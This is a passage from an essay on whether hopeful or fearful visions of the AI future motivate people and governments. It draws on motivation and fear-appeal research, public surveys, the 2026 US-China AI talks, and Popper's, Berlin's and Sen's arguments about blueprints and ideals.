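|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers, over two years | 40 German graduates | 0.41 | −0.39 |
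| A relationship with someone they had a crush on, after five months | 77 American students | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| A better course grade, over six weeks | 117 American students | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Movement in a new hip joint | Surgery patients | 0.27 | −0.43 |

In every group, people who expected success did better, while those who enjoyed picturing it did worse. The graduates with more positive fantasies had sent out fewer job applications (a correlation of −0.40). Oettingen and Mayer argue that fantasizing lets people enjoy success in advance and overlook the work and setbacks involved in reaching it.

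The pattern is a little less clear than the table suggests. Without the adjustment for expectations, the correlations of fantasies with romantic success and with grades both shrink to −0.10. Fewer than half of the 83 graduates who began the job study could be reached at the end. Since nobody assigned the fantasies, some third factor might have caused both the fantasies and the failures.

Kappes and Oettingen (2011) dealt with the last problem in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* by assigning fantasies at random. All their participants were American students.

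- They had 164 women imagine wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half went on to imagine being admired in them, and half to question whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, a sign of how much energy the body is mobilising, fell by about 1.7 points in the first half and barely moved in the second (d of roughly 0.3).
- Another 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic than those who imagined that things would go badly (about 0.6).
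- In the third experiment, students imagined either a week in which everything went really well or simply the week ahead. The first group felt less energetic at once (about 0.9). A week later, they also reported having got less done (about 0.6), and their lower energy at the start statistically accounted for the difference.

A fourth experiment, with 80 students, found that energy dropped further when the fantasy was about meeting a pressing need. This gives some reason to doubt that more vivid descriptions of what people most long for would motivate them better.

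The third experiment matters most because it followed people outside the laboratory, but only 40 of them finished it, and they rated their own week. Findings about high-heeled shoes also may not transfer to the governance of superintelligence, though the distinction between expecting a good outcome and fantasising about one does. On this evidence, an essay that gives readers good reasons to think a safe transition is achievable should help, while one that only lets them enjoy imagining the result may do some harm.

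The danger also depends on what the vision is for. Oettingen and Mayer expected fantasies to hurt only when the goal is hard to reach. They thought a pleasant picture would be enough to motivate a choice between two attractive options that are both available. A vision could therefore help people choose a direction but be a poor way to keep them working through ten years of tests, audits and delays.

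### The goal first, then the obstacle

Fernando, Burden and colleagues found that imagining a utopia made people more willing to act, while Kappes and Oettingen found that imagining a perfect week made people less energetic. The utopia researchers favour the explanation that people who describe an ideal society also compare it with their own, which keeps them aware of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the two teams measured different things. A daydream can leave people intending to act but with little energy to do so, and the utopia experiments ended before participants had to act on their intentions.

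Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person first imagines the desired future and then considers what currently stands in its way. The person comes to see the obstacle as something to overcome and the future as a goal to reach, not merely something to enjoy.

The order seems to matter. In the 197-person experiment, some participants described their utopia and then their present society, and others did the reverse. Those who began with the utopia were more motivated to act than the control groups. Those who began with the present were no different from people who had never thought about a utopia. But mental contrasting did no better than imagining a utopia alone, so the experiment is better evidence that the order matters than that adding the obstacle helps.

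Mental contrasting does not motivate everyone. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues, 2005) found that people who use it commit to a goal more strongly the more they expect to succeed, and let go of goals they think are hopeless. This is often sensible for an individual, because it saves effort for achievable goals, but it is risky for a campaign. An honest account of the obstacles to an agreement between Washington and Beijing could persuade many readers to give up.

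A vision of AI written on these principles would first describe a good future, such as one in which diseases are curable and no country has had to submit to another. It would immediately follow this with an obstacle, such as countries being unable to check what AI their rivals are training. It would then need to give readers reason to believe the obstacle can be removed, perhaps by describing an inspection method that already works. Without that reason, the contrast would motivate only readers who were already confident.

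Many appeals use the opposite order, describing the crisis first and the hopeful future last. The Foresight Institute's backcasting worksheet is closer to what the experiments support. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the goal at length, but most of the obstacles appeared only in a second essay.

### What frightening messages do

A picture of a bad future can also give people something to work against. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* calls dystopia "a utopian vision in disguise", because it describes a condition that people strive to avoid. Oettingen and colleagues also found that mental contrasting works with feared futures, if people compare the feared future with the present comforts that keep them from acting.

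The evidence on fear is much larger than the evidence on hope. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a message that stressed a danger with a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29. In the studies that tried several levels of fear, they did not find that high fear worked worse than moderate fear, although critics of scare tactics have long argued that very frightening messages make people look away. They also identified no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfire.

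That average is close to the 0.34 for writing about a utopia. The two figures come from different people, tasks and measures, so they can't show which emotion has the stronger effect, but they don't support the idea that fear fails and hope succeeds. Most of this literature also contradicts the claim that warnings paralyse people.

Two of the findings are less encouraging for AI safety. Fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for things they must keep doing, such as exercise. A frightened government might therefore be more likely to sign an agreement than to keep to it for a decade. The effect was also larger when the message included a statement about efficacy. In one pair of samples, each with just under 280 people, a threatening message had almost no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81).

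In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when messages said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they left this out. Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without).

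Contrary to this pattern, messages that cast doubt on the recommended action did slightly better than messages that said nothing about whether it works (0.23 against 0.18). There were only 17 such comparisons, but they suggest that the efficacy result may not always hold. Most of the comparisons also come from separate studies that differed in other ways, and only one study varied the two kinds of reassurance independently.

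If the result holds, it helps to explain why fear might not slow an AI race. The recommended action for the head of an AI company is restraint, which in an assurance game is worthwhile only if the rival is careful too. A warning that doesn't make the rival seem more likely to be careful leaves the executive frightened but still racing. People who read about the robot city also saw nothing useful they could do about it. In these studies, having an action that people believe would help seems to matter more than whether the picture is hopeful or grim.

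A more basic reason not to rely on the fear literature is that about 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, where the frightened person is usually the one who benefits from acting. Eleven comparisons, with 2,228 people, dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.06, close to zero. AI safety belongs with those topics because individuals can't protect themselves from a dangerous AI system by changing their own behavior, the way smokers can reduce their risk by quitting. The usual figure of about 0.3 is therefore probably far too high for AI.

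### Climate messages in 63 countries

Climate change resembles AI in this respect, and it has been the subject of a much larger trial. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 short interventions, which experts had proposed, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured four outcomes, and a different approach came out ahead on each of the first three:

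| Outcome | What worked best | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Gloomy, alarming facts | 12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees | Nothing | No increase |

Several of the interventions reduced the effort people put into planting trees. The gains on the other outcomes came largely from people who were not sceptical about climate change to begin with.

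Which approach worked better in the trial depended on the outcome measured. Alarm was by far the best way to get people to share a message, which may partly explain why frightening stories about AI spread so well. Thinking about somebody who will live in the future did more for policy support, which a government needs before it can make voters wait for AI's benefits. But the gain was only 2.6%, and neither approach increased the number of trees planted, the only outcome that required work.

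### Headlines about AI

Experiments on messages about AI have so far mainly measured what people worry about. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its current harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

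Survey respondents worried much more about AI's present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, at least over the length of the survey. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of doom crowds out other concerns, and it weakens one argument for switching to positive visions.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, however, and a concerned person may do nothing. Their experiments don't show whether someone who has read about AI's benefits is more willing to wait for a new drug, or to vote for a politician who would slow AI down. A positive vision is supposed to make such sacrifices easier.

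### From volunteers to companies

Most of these studies used students or paid online participants, and most recorded only what people felt or said they would do. Others measured outcomes such as job offers, exam grades, donations of up to a dollar and the trees. None of the experiments measured how a company or government acted.

Companies differ from individuals in how they make decisions as well as in size. A company decides through managers, investors and budgets, and it watches its competitors while it decides. A chief executive who felt hopeful after reading an essay would still need to trust a rival as much as before, unless the essay had also changed the payoffs.

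Individual motivation can affect organisations in other ways, because voters choose governments and skilled staff choose employers. The AI company employees who signed the letter on pacing each took a small public step at some personal risk, which is the kind of action these experiments could study. Given the evidence about efficacy, a message to such people should name a step that would work if enough of them took it. Naming such a step may matter more than whether the message opens with hope or fear.

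A better experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers have already run AI race games in the laboratory. They could show some pairs a shared picture of a good outcome, others a warning, and others both, and then count the unsafe moves. They could also vary whether each player knows that the other has seen the same message. Players with a few dollars at stake would be a poor stand-in for a board of directors, but the experiment would at least measure restraint towards a rival.

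## Do publics and governments want the same future from AI?

A picture of the future can coordinate rivals only if they would all accept it. Surveys give some idea of what the public wants and fears from AI. The best evidence of what governments want is their published plans and what the United States and China agreed on in the autumn of 2026.

### What 81,000 people wished for

The largest study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked them, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then classified each person by their main wish.

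| Main wish | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising daily life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

The most common wish came from less than a fifth of the users, but several of the wishes are closely related. Many people first talked about productivity, then about their families when the interviewer asked what the productivity was for. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

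Fewer than one person in ten put disease, poverty or climate change first, although the company leaders' essays present cures as AI's main appeal. This is partly because the question asks what AI would do "for you". A question about the best possible world in 2045 would probably have produced more answers about cures and fewer about everyday tasks such as managing email. The study is therefore good evidence of people's private hopes, but poor evidence of their views on who should control AI or how countries should divide the gains.

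People's wishes for AI varied by region. People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business, often because they had no access to investors. North Americans more often wanted help managing busy lives. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and many of them linked this to supporting their parents. These wishes don't conflict, because helping someone in Uganda start a business doesn't prevent a manager in Denmark from having a calmer life.

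The participants were not typical of the public. Anthropic acknowledges that they already used Claude and found it worth using, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. By its measure, 67% of them viewed AI positively, and the share was at least 60% in every country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and found only 17% positive and 42% negative. Even heavy users of AI were more often negative (34%) than positive (23%). Annenberg offered a middle answer, which many people chose, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still large. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so its East Asian results are weak evidence about the views of the Chinese public, whose government matters most to an agreement with Washington.

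### Too fast, for different reasons

Representative surveys of Americans show much more agreement, mostly about what worries them. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Some 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% felt both equally.

People agree even more about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February 2026, found that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% wanted it faster. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) also chose "too quickly". An AP-NORC poll in October likewise found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

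But people can choose "too quickly" because they fear for their jobs, their privacy or the survival of humanity. This ambiguity makes it easier to form a coalition, since members don't have to agree on which fear is right, but it helps less when they have to choose a law. A limit on training the largest models might reassure people who fear extinction, but it would do very little for an accountant whose employer can replace them with a model already on sale.

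Interviewees told Anthropic about varied fears. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values, and they could name any number of worries.

| Worry | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Weakening of people's own thinking | 16.3% |
| Too little law and oversight | 14.7% |
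| Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13.1% |
| AI that is too restricted | 11.7% |
| Extinction or loss of control | 6.7% |

The evidence here only partly supports Popper's claim that people agree more readily on evils than on ideals. People named 2.3 worries on average but had only one main wish each, so the two tables can't be compared line by line. Still, fewer than a third of participants shared even the most common worry, and some worries conflict, with some people thinking governments regulate AI too little and others thinking its makers have already restricted it too much. Respondents in the American polls seem to agree more, partly because pollsters offered them a short list of answers, including "too quickly".

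Fears also differ between countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more excited or concerned about AI. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 44-point difference. An appeal to fear would therefore have a more receptive audience in the United States than in China.

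The dangers people worry about also differ by region. In Anthropic's study, North Americans worried more than average about weak governance (18%), and Western Europeans about surveillance (17%). In East Asia, 12% worried about weak governance and 7% about surveillance, while people there worried more that AI would weaken their thinking (18%) or take away meaning (13%). A treaty to stop governments from abusing AI would therefore address a concern that is much more common in some regions than in others.

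Public opinion may change. Gallup found that in 2026, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and people of both parties wanted the benefits but feared the disruption. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports YouGov data showing that Americans doubt everyone will benefit. A vision of shared abundance has to overcome that doubt before it can persuade anyone to wait for it. None of these surveys asked how long people would wait for a cure if waiting made AI safer, which is the question a government considering a slowdown would most need answered.

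### Four official futures

Governments have been more explicit about their goals than the public has, and their goals conflict more.

| Source | Goal it names | Who should set the rules |
|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Global dominance" in AI, leading to a "new golden age of human flourishing" | The United States, with allies using American technology |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | AI as an "international public good" | Sovereign states, working mainly through the United Nations |
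| India's AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | "Welfare for all" and happiness for all | Governments cooperating voluntarily |
| The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first meeting set for July 2026 | AI that serves the UN's development goals and narrows digital divides | A forum open to every member state, without power to bind them |

All four promise prosperity, and an official from any of these governments could applaud the Indian motto. They disagree about which country should lead. The United States and China could both prosper, but the United States has made dominance its stated goal, which China could share only by accepting a lower rank. The American plan also calls for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI.

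China's wording is easier for other countries to accept, and it also serves Chinese interests. If AI is a public good, American export controls on chips look like an attempt to hoard it. China has also sought to lead, and its 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. Chinese commentators thought that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

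The two governments disagree just as sharply over who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him and adds that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The US government would therefore reject a vision that depends on a world body, however attractive its picture of health or leisure.

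### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, included talks on AI guardrails but ended with nothing signed, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had supported the talks, arguing that criminals could misuse a powerful model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether a company in San Francisco or Shenzhen had built it. In Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026), Mark Esposito similarly said that both countries want to stop non-state actors from releasing dangerous models, but he was less sure that this would ever produce a verifiable treaty.

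The U.S. and China resumed talks on AI before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents, and the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

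Trump and Xi differed sharply on AI in their statements on 24 September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

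Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for "SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House added that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" from now on, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two agreements seventh and calls the technology AI throughout.

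The name "super intelligence" could cause trouble later because Trump uses it for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond the best humans. A promise to report "SI incidents" might cover a misbehaving chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet. Neither the fact sheet nor Xinhua's list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

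In the following weeks the two countries still disagreed about how serious the danger was. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

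On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later the US and Chinese leaders met again, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. In its account of the meeting, China repeated that AI should stay "always under human control".

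The most specific result came out a day later, in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

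Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November. By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

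### A future or a danger?

These talks are almost entirely about dangers. The channel covers accidents and attacks, and the military understanding covers machines starting a battle by themselves. The dialogue's mandate mentions "benefits", but neither government named one it wanted the two countries to pursue together.

"Always under human control" comes closest to a shared vision, because it rules out futures in which people hand lasting authority to AI systems. But it doesn't specify which humans would be in control. The US and Chinese governments can both endorse it because each can imagine its own people in charge. A government that used obedient AI to watch every citizen would satisfy the phrase, and so would a company that kept a superintelligent system for itself.

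The United States and China agree only up to a point, even on dangers. Neither gains anything from a criminal with a powerful hacking model or from an accident that looks like an attack, so those were the natural places to start. They agree much less when a danger to one country is an advantage to the other. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing regards the measures that protect that lead as a danger to China. The claim that evils are easier to agree on than ideals is therefore too simple for rivals, since each may see the other's success as an evil.

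The two governments got this far without a common picture of the future, which counts against the claim that rivals need one before they can cooperate. But they agreed on nothing that would slow the race, such as a limit on pace, common tests or inspections. People who want a shared vision could argue that fear alone could not produce more cooperation than this. Other explanations fit just as well, including the chip dispute, the lack of a way to verify promises, and a president who did not want his country's companies to slow down. Three meetings in seven months are too few to show which explanation is right.

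### One person's ideal

The standard objection to any shared vision is that some groups fear the future that others want. American dominance is an obvious example, and Anthropic's interviews contain smaller ones. An entrepreneur in Honduras pictured relaxing while AI did the work and built up the wealth, but a writer in the United States had already lost a job to AI. The same person can also both want and fear something from AI. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

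People usually reply that broad wishes overlap even when detailed ideals do not. The interviews support this fairly well for free time. Only 11% made it their main wish, but half of all participants mentioned saving time as a benefit. The support is weaker for health, though it was the most common theme among people who wanted AI to transform society. Few people in China or the United States would object to a neighbour having more free time or better health. But the goals written into the American and Chinese plans are rank and control, which can't be shared in this way.

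The wishes that overlap are also modest. Some 81% of the participants said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, using the models of 2025. Leaving work on time and collecting the children from school don't require superintelligence, and a government could slow frontier research and still let most of these people have most of what they asked for. Cures are harder to achieve. A software engineer in Poland hoped that faster progress in AI would help to find one for a daughter's neural disorder, and called this "what matters most to me". Nearly everyone would share that wish, but a delay would harm the family much more than the voters who approved it.

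## What did Popper think was wrong with aiming at a blueprint?

Karl Popper worked out his case against blueprints during the Second World War. The war and the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, prompted him to begin *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He gave an early version of the argument in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and reality in society", and developed it in the book's ninth chapter. He returned to the subject in a June 1947 address in Brussels, *Utopia and Violence*. The technology blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduced the 1940 lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a warning to software engineers who want to tear a system down and build a perfect one.

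Popper criticised a view he called Utopianism, which he found all too attractive. It holds that an action is rational only if it serves some end, and that intermediate ends matter only as steps towards ultimate ones. Politicians must therefore decide what the ideal state would be, and plan a route to it, before they can act rationally. Backcasting from an imagined 2045 also starts with the end state and then works out the route, though nobody has to act on the result.

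Popper replied that an action needs a goal, but the goal need not be a final state of society. A hospital, for example, serves people who are ill now. Anyone who cares about happiness and misery must judge a policy partly by its immediate effects, whatever it may contribute to a distant future.

Popper also had seven narrower objections to blueprints. Some apply to anyone committed to a picture of the good society, some only to people whose picture is detailed, and some only to rulers who impose one.

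### Arguing about ends

Science can help people choose means but not ends. In Popper's example, a physicist can't use physics to decide whether to build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb. People can still argue about ends, as Popper did himself, but they may never agree. A government that bases every policy on one ideal can't leave that ideal unsettled, so it has to win over or crush the people who hold other ideals. Popper compares such disputes to conflicts between religions.

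This counts against imposing an ideal, but not against having one. Catholics and Protestants still disagree about salvation, but they largely stopped fighting over it once states no longer enforced one answer.

However, Popper set a demanding standard for peaceful persuasion. He counted propaganda as a violent method, and he distrusted even gentle persuasion by people who were certain they were right. By that standard, anyone who campaigns for a vision must be willing to let the audience change it.

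### Knowledge and mistakes

In the 1940 lecture, Popper says that the knowledge needed to redesign a whole society is "simply non-existent". An engineer can plan an entire factory on paper only because earlier engineers learned from many small mistakes with earlier machines. Nobody has comparable experience of replacing a society. This objection applies to detailed visions, since every added detail is another guess about how people and institutions will behave. A general hope, such as an end to poverty, involves less guesswork but also gives a reformer less guidance.

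Econlib objects that Popper's reformers may not know enough either. The engineers who kept refining the Porsche 911 understood cars, but probably no one understands society as well. Popper can partly accept this, because his method depends more on reformers noticing their mistakes than on avoiding them. But to notice them, reformers must be able to tell which reform had which effect.

Popper wants to change one institution at a time so that people can tell what each change did. Suppose a country introduces ten reforms in the same year and unemployment rises. Any of the ten could be responsible, or several together, and the country can't tell which because it has only seen the results of all ten and of none. Popper agrees that an experiment with socialism in one isolated village would teach little. But a new tax or a new kind of insurance is also an experiment, and it takes place under normal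 conditions.

Someone with a very detailed blueprint could accept this argument and carry out the plan slowly, because the argument rules out only doing everything at once. Another weakness is that some reforms work only in combination. Giving farmers legal title to their land may achieve little until courts will enforce the title and banks will lend against it. A government that tried these reforms separately might conclude that all three were useless.

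Popper also assumes that a failed reform does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct. This is reasonable for an insurance scheme but would be less so in the compressed decade MacAskill describes, when the next decision might be due before anyone had corrected the last one.

Planners also need criticism to learn whether their measures work, and Popper thinks they will end up suppressing it. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so the planners have to ignore a lot of complaints. They can't silence the unreasonable ones without silencing reasonable ones too. It also becomes harder for anyone to admit that the plan has failed, because people have already made sacrifices for it and powerful interests now depend on it.

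A political party that publishes a detailed programme and stands for election will hear plenty of criticism, so this objection applies only to rulers who can silence people. But Popper thought that a blueprint leads to such rulers. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes his statement in *The Open Society* that it demands "a strong centralized rule of a few".

This seems too strong. Britain's Labour government of 1945 nationalised the coal mines and the railways, created the National Health Service, and left office after losing the 1951 election. Popper could answer that these were separate reforms of single institutions, since health and insurance are among his examples of piecemeal engineering. But then a very ambitious programme can count as piecemeal, as long as voters can stop it partway.

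### Changing ideals and the people who pay

A new society takes longer to build than one leader has, and ideas about what it should be are likely to change along the way. The next generation may want something else, and the work already done may lead away from what they want. If they change direction, the generation after them may face the same problem. Popper concludes that the method fails unless the planners stop people from changing their minds, which again requires force.

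This is a problem even when nobody imposes the ideal. The members of a commune may choose it freely and want a different life 20 years later. The argument therefore counts against any vision fixed in advance, but much less against one people are free to revise. It also assumes that the steps towards the ideal have little value of their own. But a government that builds schools on the way to an ideal still has the schools if it later abandons that ideal.

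Popper also insists that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". If leaders may sacrifice today's people for tomorrow's, their successors may sacrifice tomorrow's people for the next generation, and so on. He adds that nobody should weigh one person's misery against the happiness of others, however many others there are.

Popper objects here to making other people suffer for a vision. People can hold a vision without doing that, and they can make their own sacrifices for it. Taken strictly, the rule would also forbid much of ordinary government, such as demolishing a few homes to build a railway that millions will enjoy. It also gives no answer when either choice would cause misery, as when a government must decide whether to postpone a cure to prevent a catastrophe.

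### Evils that people can point to

Popper's last argument explains why evils should be easier to agree on than ideals. Poverty, war and disease exist now, and those who suffer from them can describe them. Everyone else, Popper said in the 1940 lecture, can hardly deny that they would not want to change places with the sufferers. Ideals, he argued, come only from dreams, and in 1947 he said that people can proclaim them but not discuss them. He overstated this, since he had said earlier in the same address that ends are open to rational criticism.

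The argument gives reformers a reason to build coalitions around evils. It doesn't count against having a vision, or even a detailed one.

It also covers less than it seems to, because people who agree on an evil may not agree on the remedy. Popper's own example of a direct attack on poverty is to guarantee everyone a minimum income. Participants in the World Economic Forum's workshops split over almost exactly this proposal. (The political scientist Charles Lindblom later argued that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for.)

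Popper thinks evils are easy to discuss because people are already experiencing them. But people can only imagine or infer a danger that has never occurred, much as they do an ideal. When he warned in 1947 that new weapons might destroy civilisation, his audience at least knew what had happened to Hiroshima. His argument therefore gives more support to appeals about the harm AI is already doing than to appeals about the danger of extinction.

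### "May or may not have a blueprint"

Popper thought reformers could keep their ideals. In the 1940 lecture, he writes that the piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", and may or may not hope that humanity will one day reach an ideal state. In *Utopia and Violence*, he writes, "I do not criticize political ideals as such". He points out that people once called civil peace impossible and then achieved it, and he sees no reason why an international court and police force should not succeed too.

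Popper allows an individual reformer to keep even a detailed blueprint of a whole society, as long as the reformer doesn't use it to set priorities. The reformer should look for the most urgent evils and fight them, with or without an ideal in mind.

Popper does not discuss whether the blueprint may serve any other purpose. Suppose two health schemes would relieve the same suffering at the same cost, and one would also bring society closer to the reformer's ideal. Popper's method seems to allow choosing that scheme, provided the government can still reverse it and critics can still attack it. *Principles and Policies* similarly concludes that piecemeal engineering does not necessarily remove the need for political ideals.

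The concession is much less useful to people who want to spread a shared vision. In 1947 Popper told his audience that, however much they owed to an inspiring vision, they should not think it their "mission to open the eyes of others to its beauty". He wanted them instead to persuade others that a particular evil was urgent and that they could get rid of it.

An international police force does not fit this rule neatly, because it is a distant goal that many countries would have to share before it could exist. Popper allows it because it is a single institution meant to combat a known evil, war. He therefore distinguishes remedies for particular evils, which can be distant and ambitious, from designs for a wholly good society.

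### When good things conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised a different difficulty. In essays such as "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he argued that real goods conflict. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and a judge who shows mercy may have to depart from strict justice. No common scale shows how much of one good to give up for another.

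In Popper's account, planners lack knowledge that they might conceivably acquire. Berlin thought that no amount of knowledge or intelligence would let people design a society that had every good thing in full, because the idea of such a society makes no sense, like the idea of a square circle.

Berlin's argument bears more directly on the content of a vision than the others here. It counts against any picture of the future in which nobody has to give anything up, even if nobody imposes it. It leaves room for a vision that is open about what people would have to give up, such as a society that accepts slower growth in return for more equality. The argument also applies to small reforms, because they trade one good for another. Berlin did not think this made politics hopeless. He wanted governments to keep an uneasy balance among competing goods and to put avoiding extreme suffering first,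 which in practice is close to Popper's advice.

### Comparing without an ideal

Political philosophers have debated the same question about justice. John Rawls held that a theory of the ideally just society comes first, because without it reformers have no goal. Economist and philosopher Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, answered that people can compare two options without knowing the best one. They can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Similarly, a United States in which everyone had health insurance would be more just than one in which 40 million people had none, even if its other faults remained.

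Sen adds that knowing the ideal would not settle such comparisons, because societies can fall short of it in different ways. One may restrict speech while another leaves people poor, and the ideal does not determine which is closer to it. Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen applies this point to action as well as judgment, and thinks people should remove injustices they can recognise without aiming at perfect justice.

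The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that this is a poor way to choose a route, and that to start without an ideal is "to dive blind". *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll, 2016) quotes his version of the mountain comparison. If the aim is to reach the highest peak, it matters less which of two smaller peaks is higher than which one is on a feasible path to the highest. Reformers who correct one injustice after another could end up on a smaller peak, where every small change makes things worse, even though they could have reached a better society by another route.

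Sen and Simmons are partly answering different questions. Sen is right that a country can judge universal health insurance to be an improvement without a theory of perfect justice, but Simmons is also right that an improvement can close off a better option, which comparing the two immediate choices won't reveal. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives a severe example, in which a society could become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. The post argues that reformers need a theory of the ideal to think about such choices, though Popper would have refused the sacrifice.

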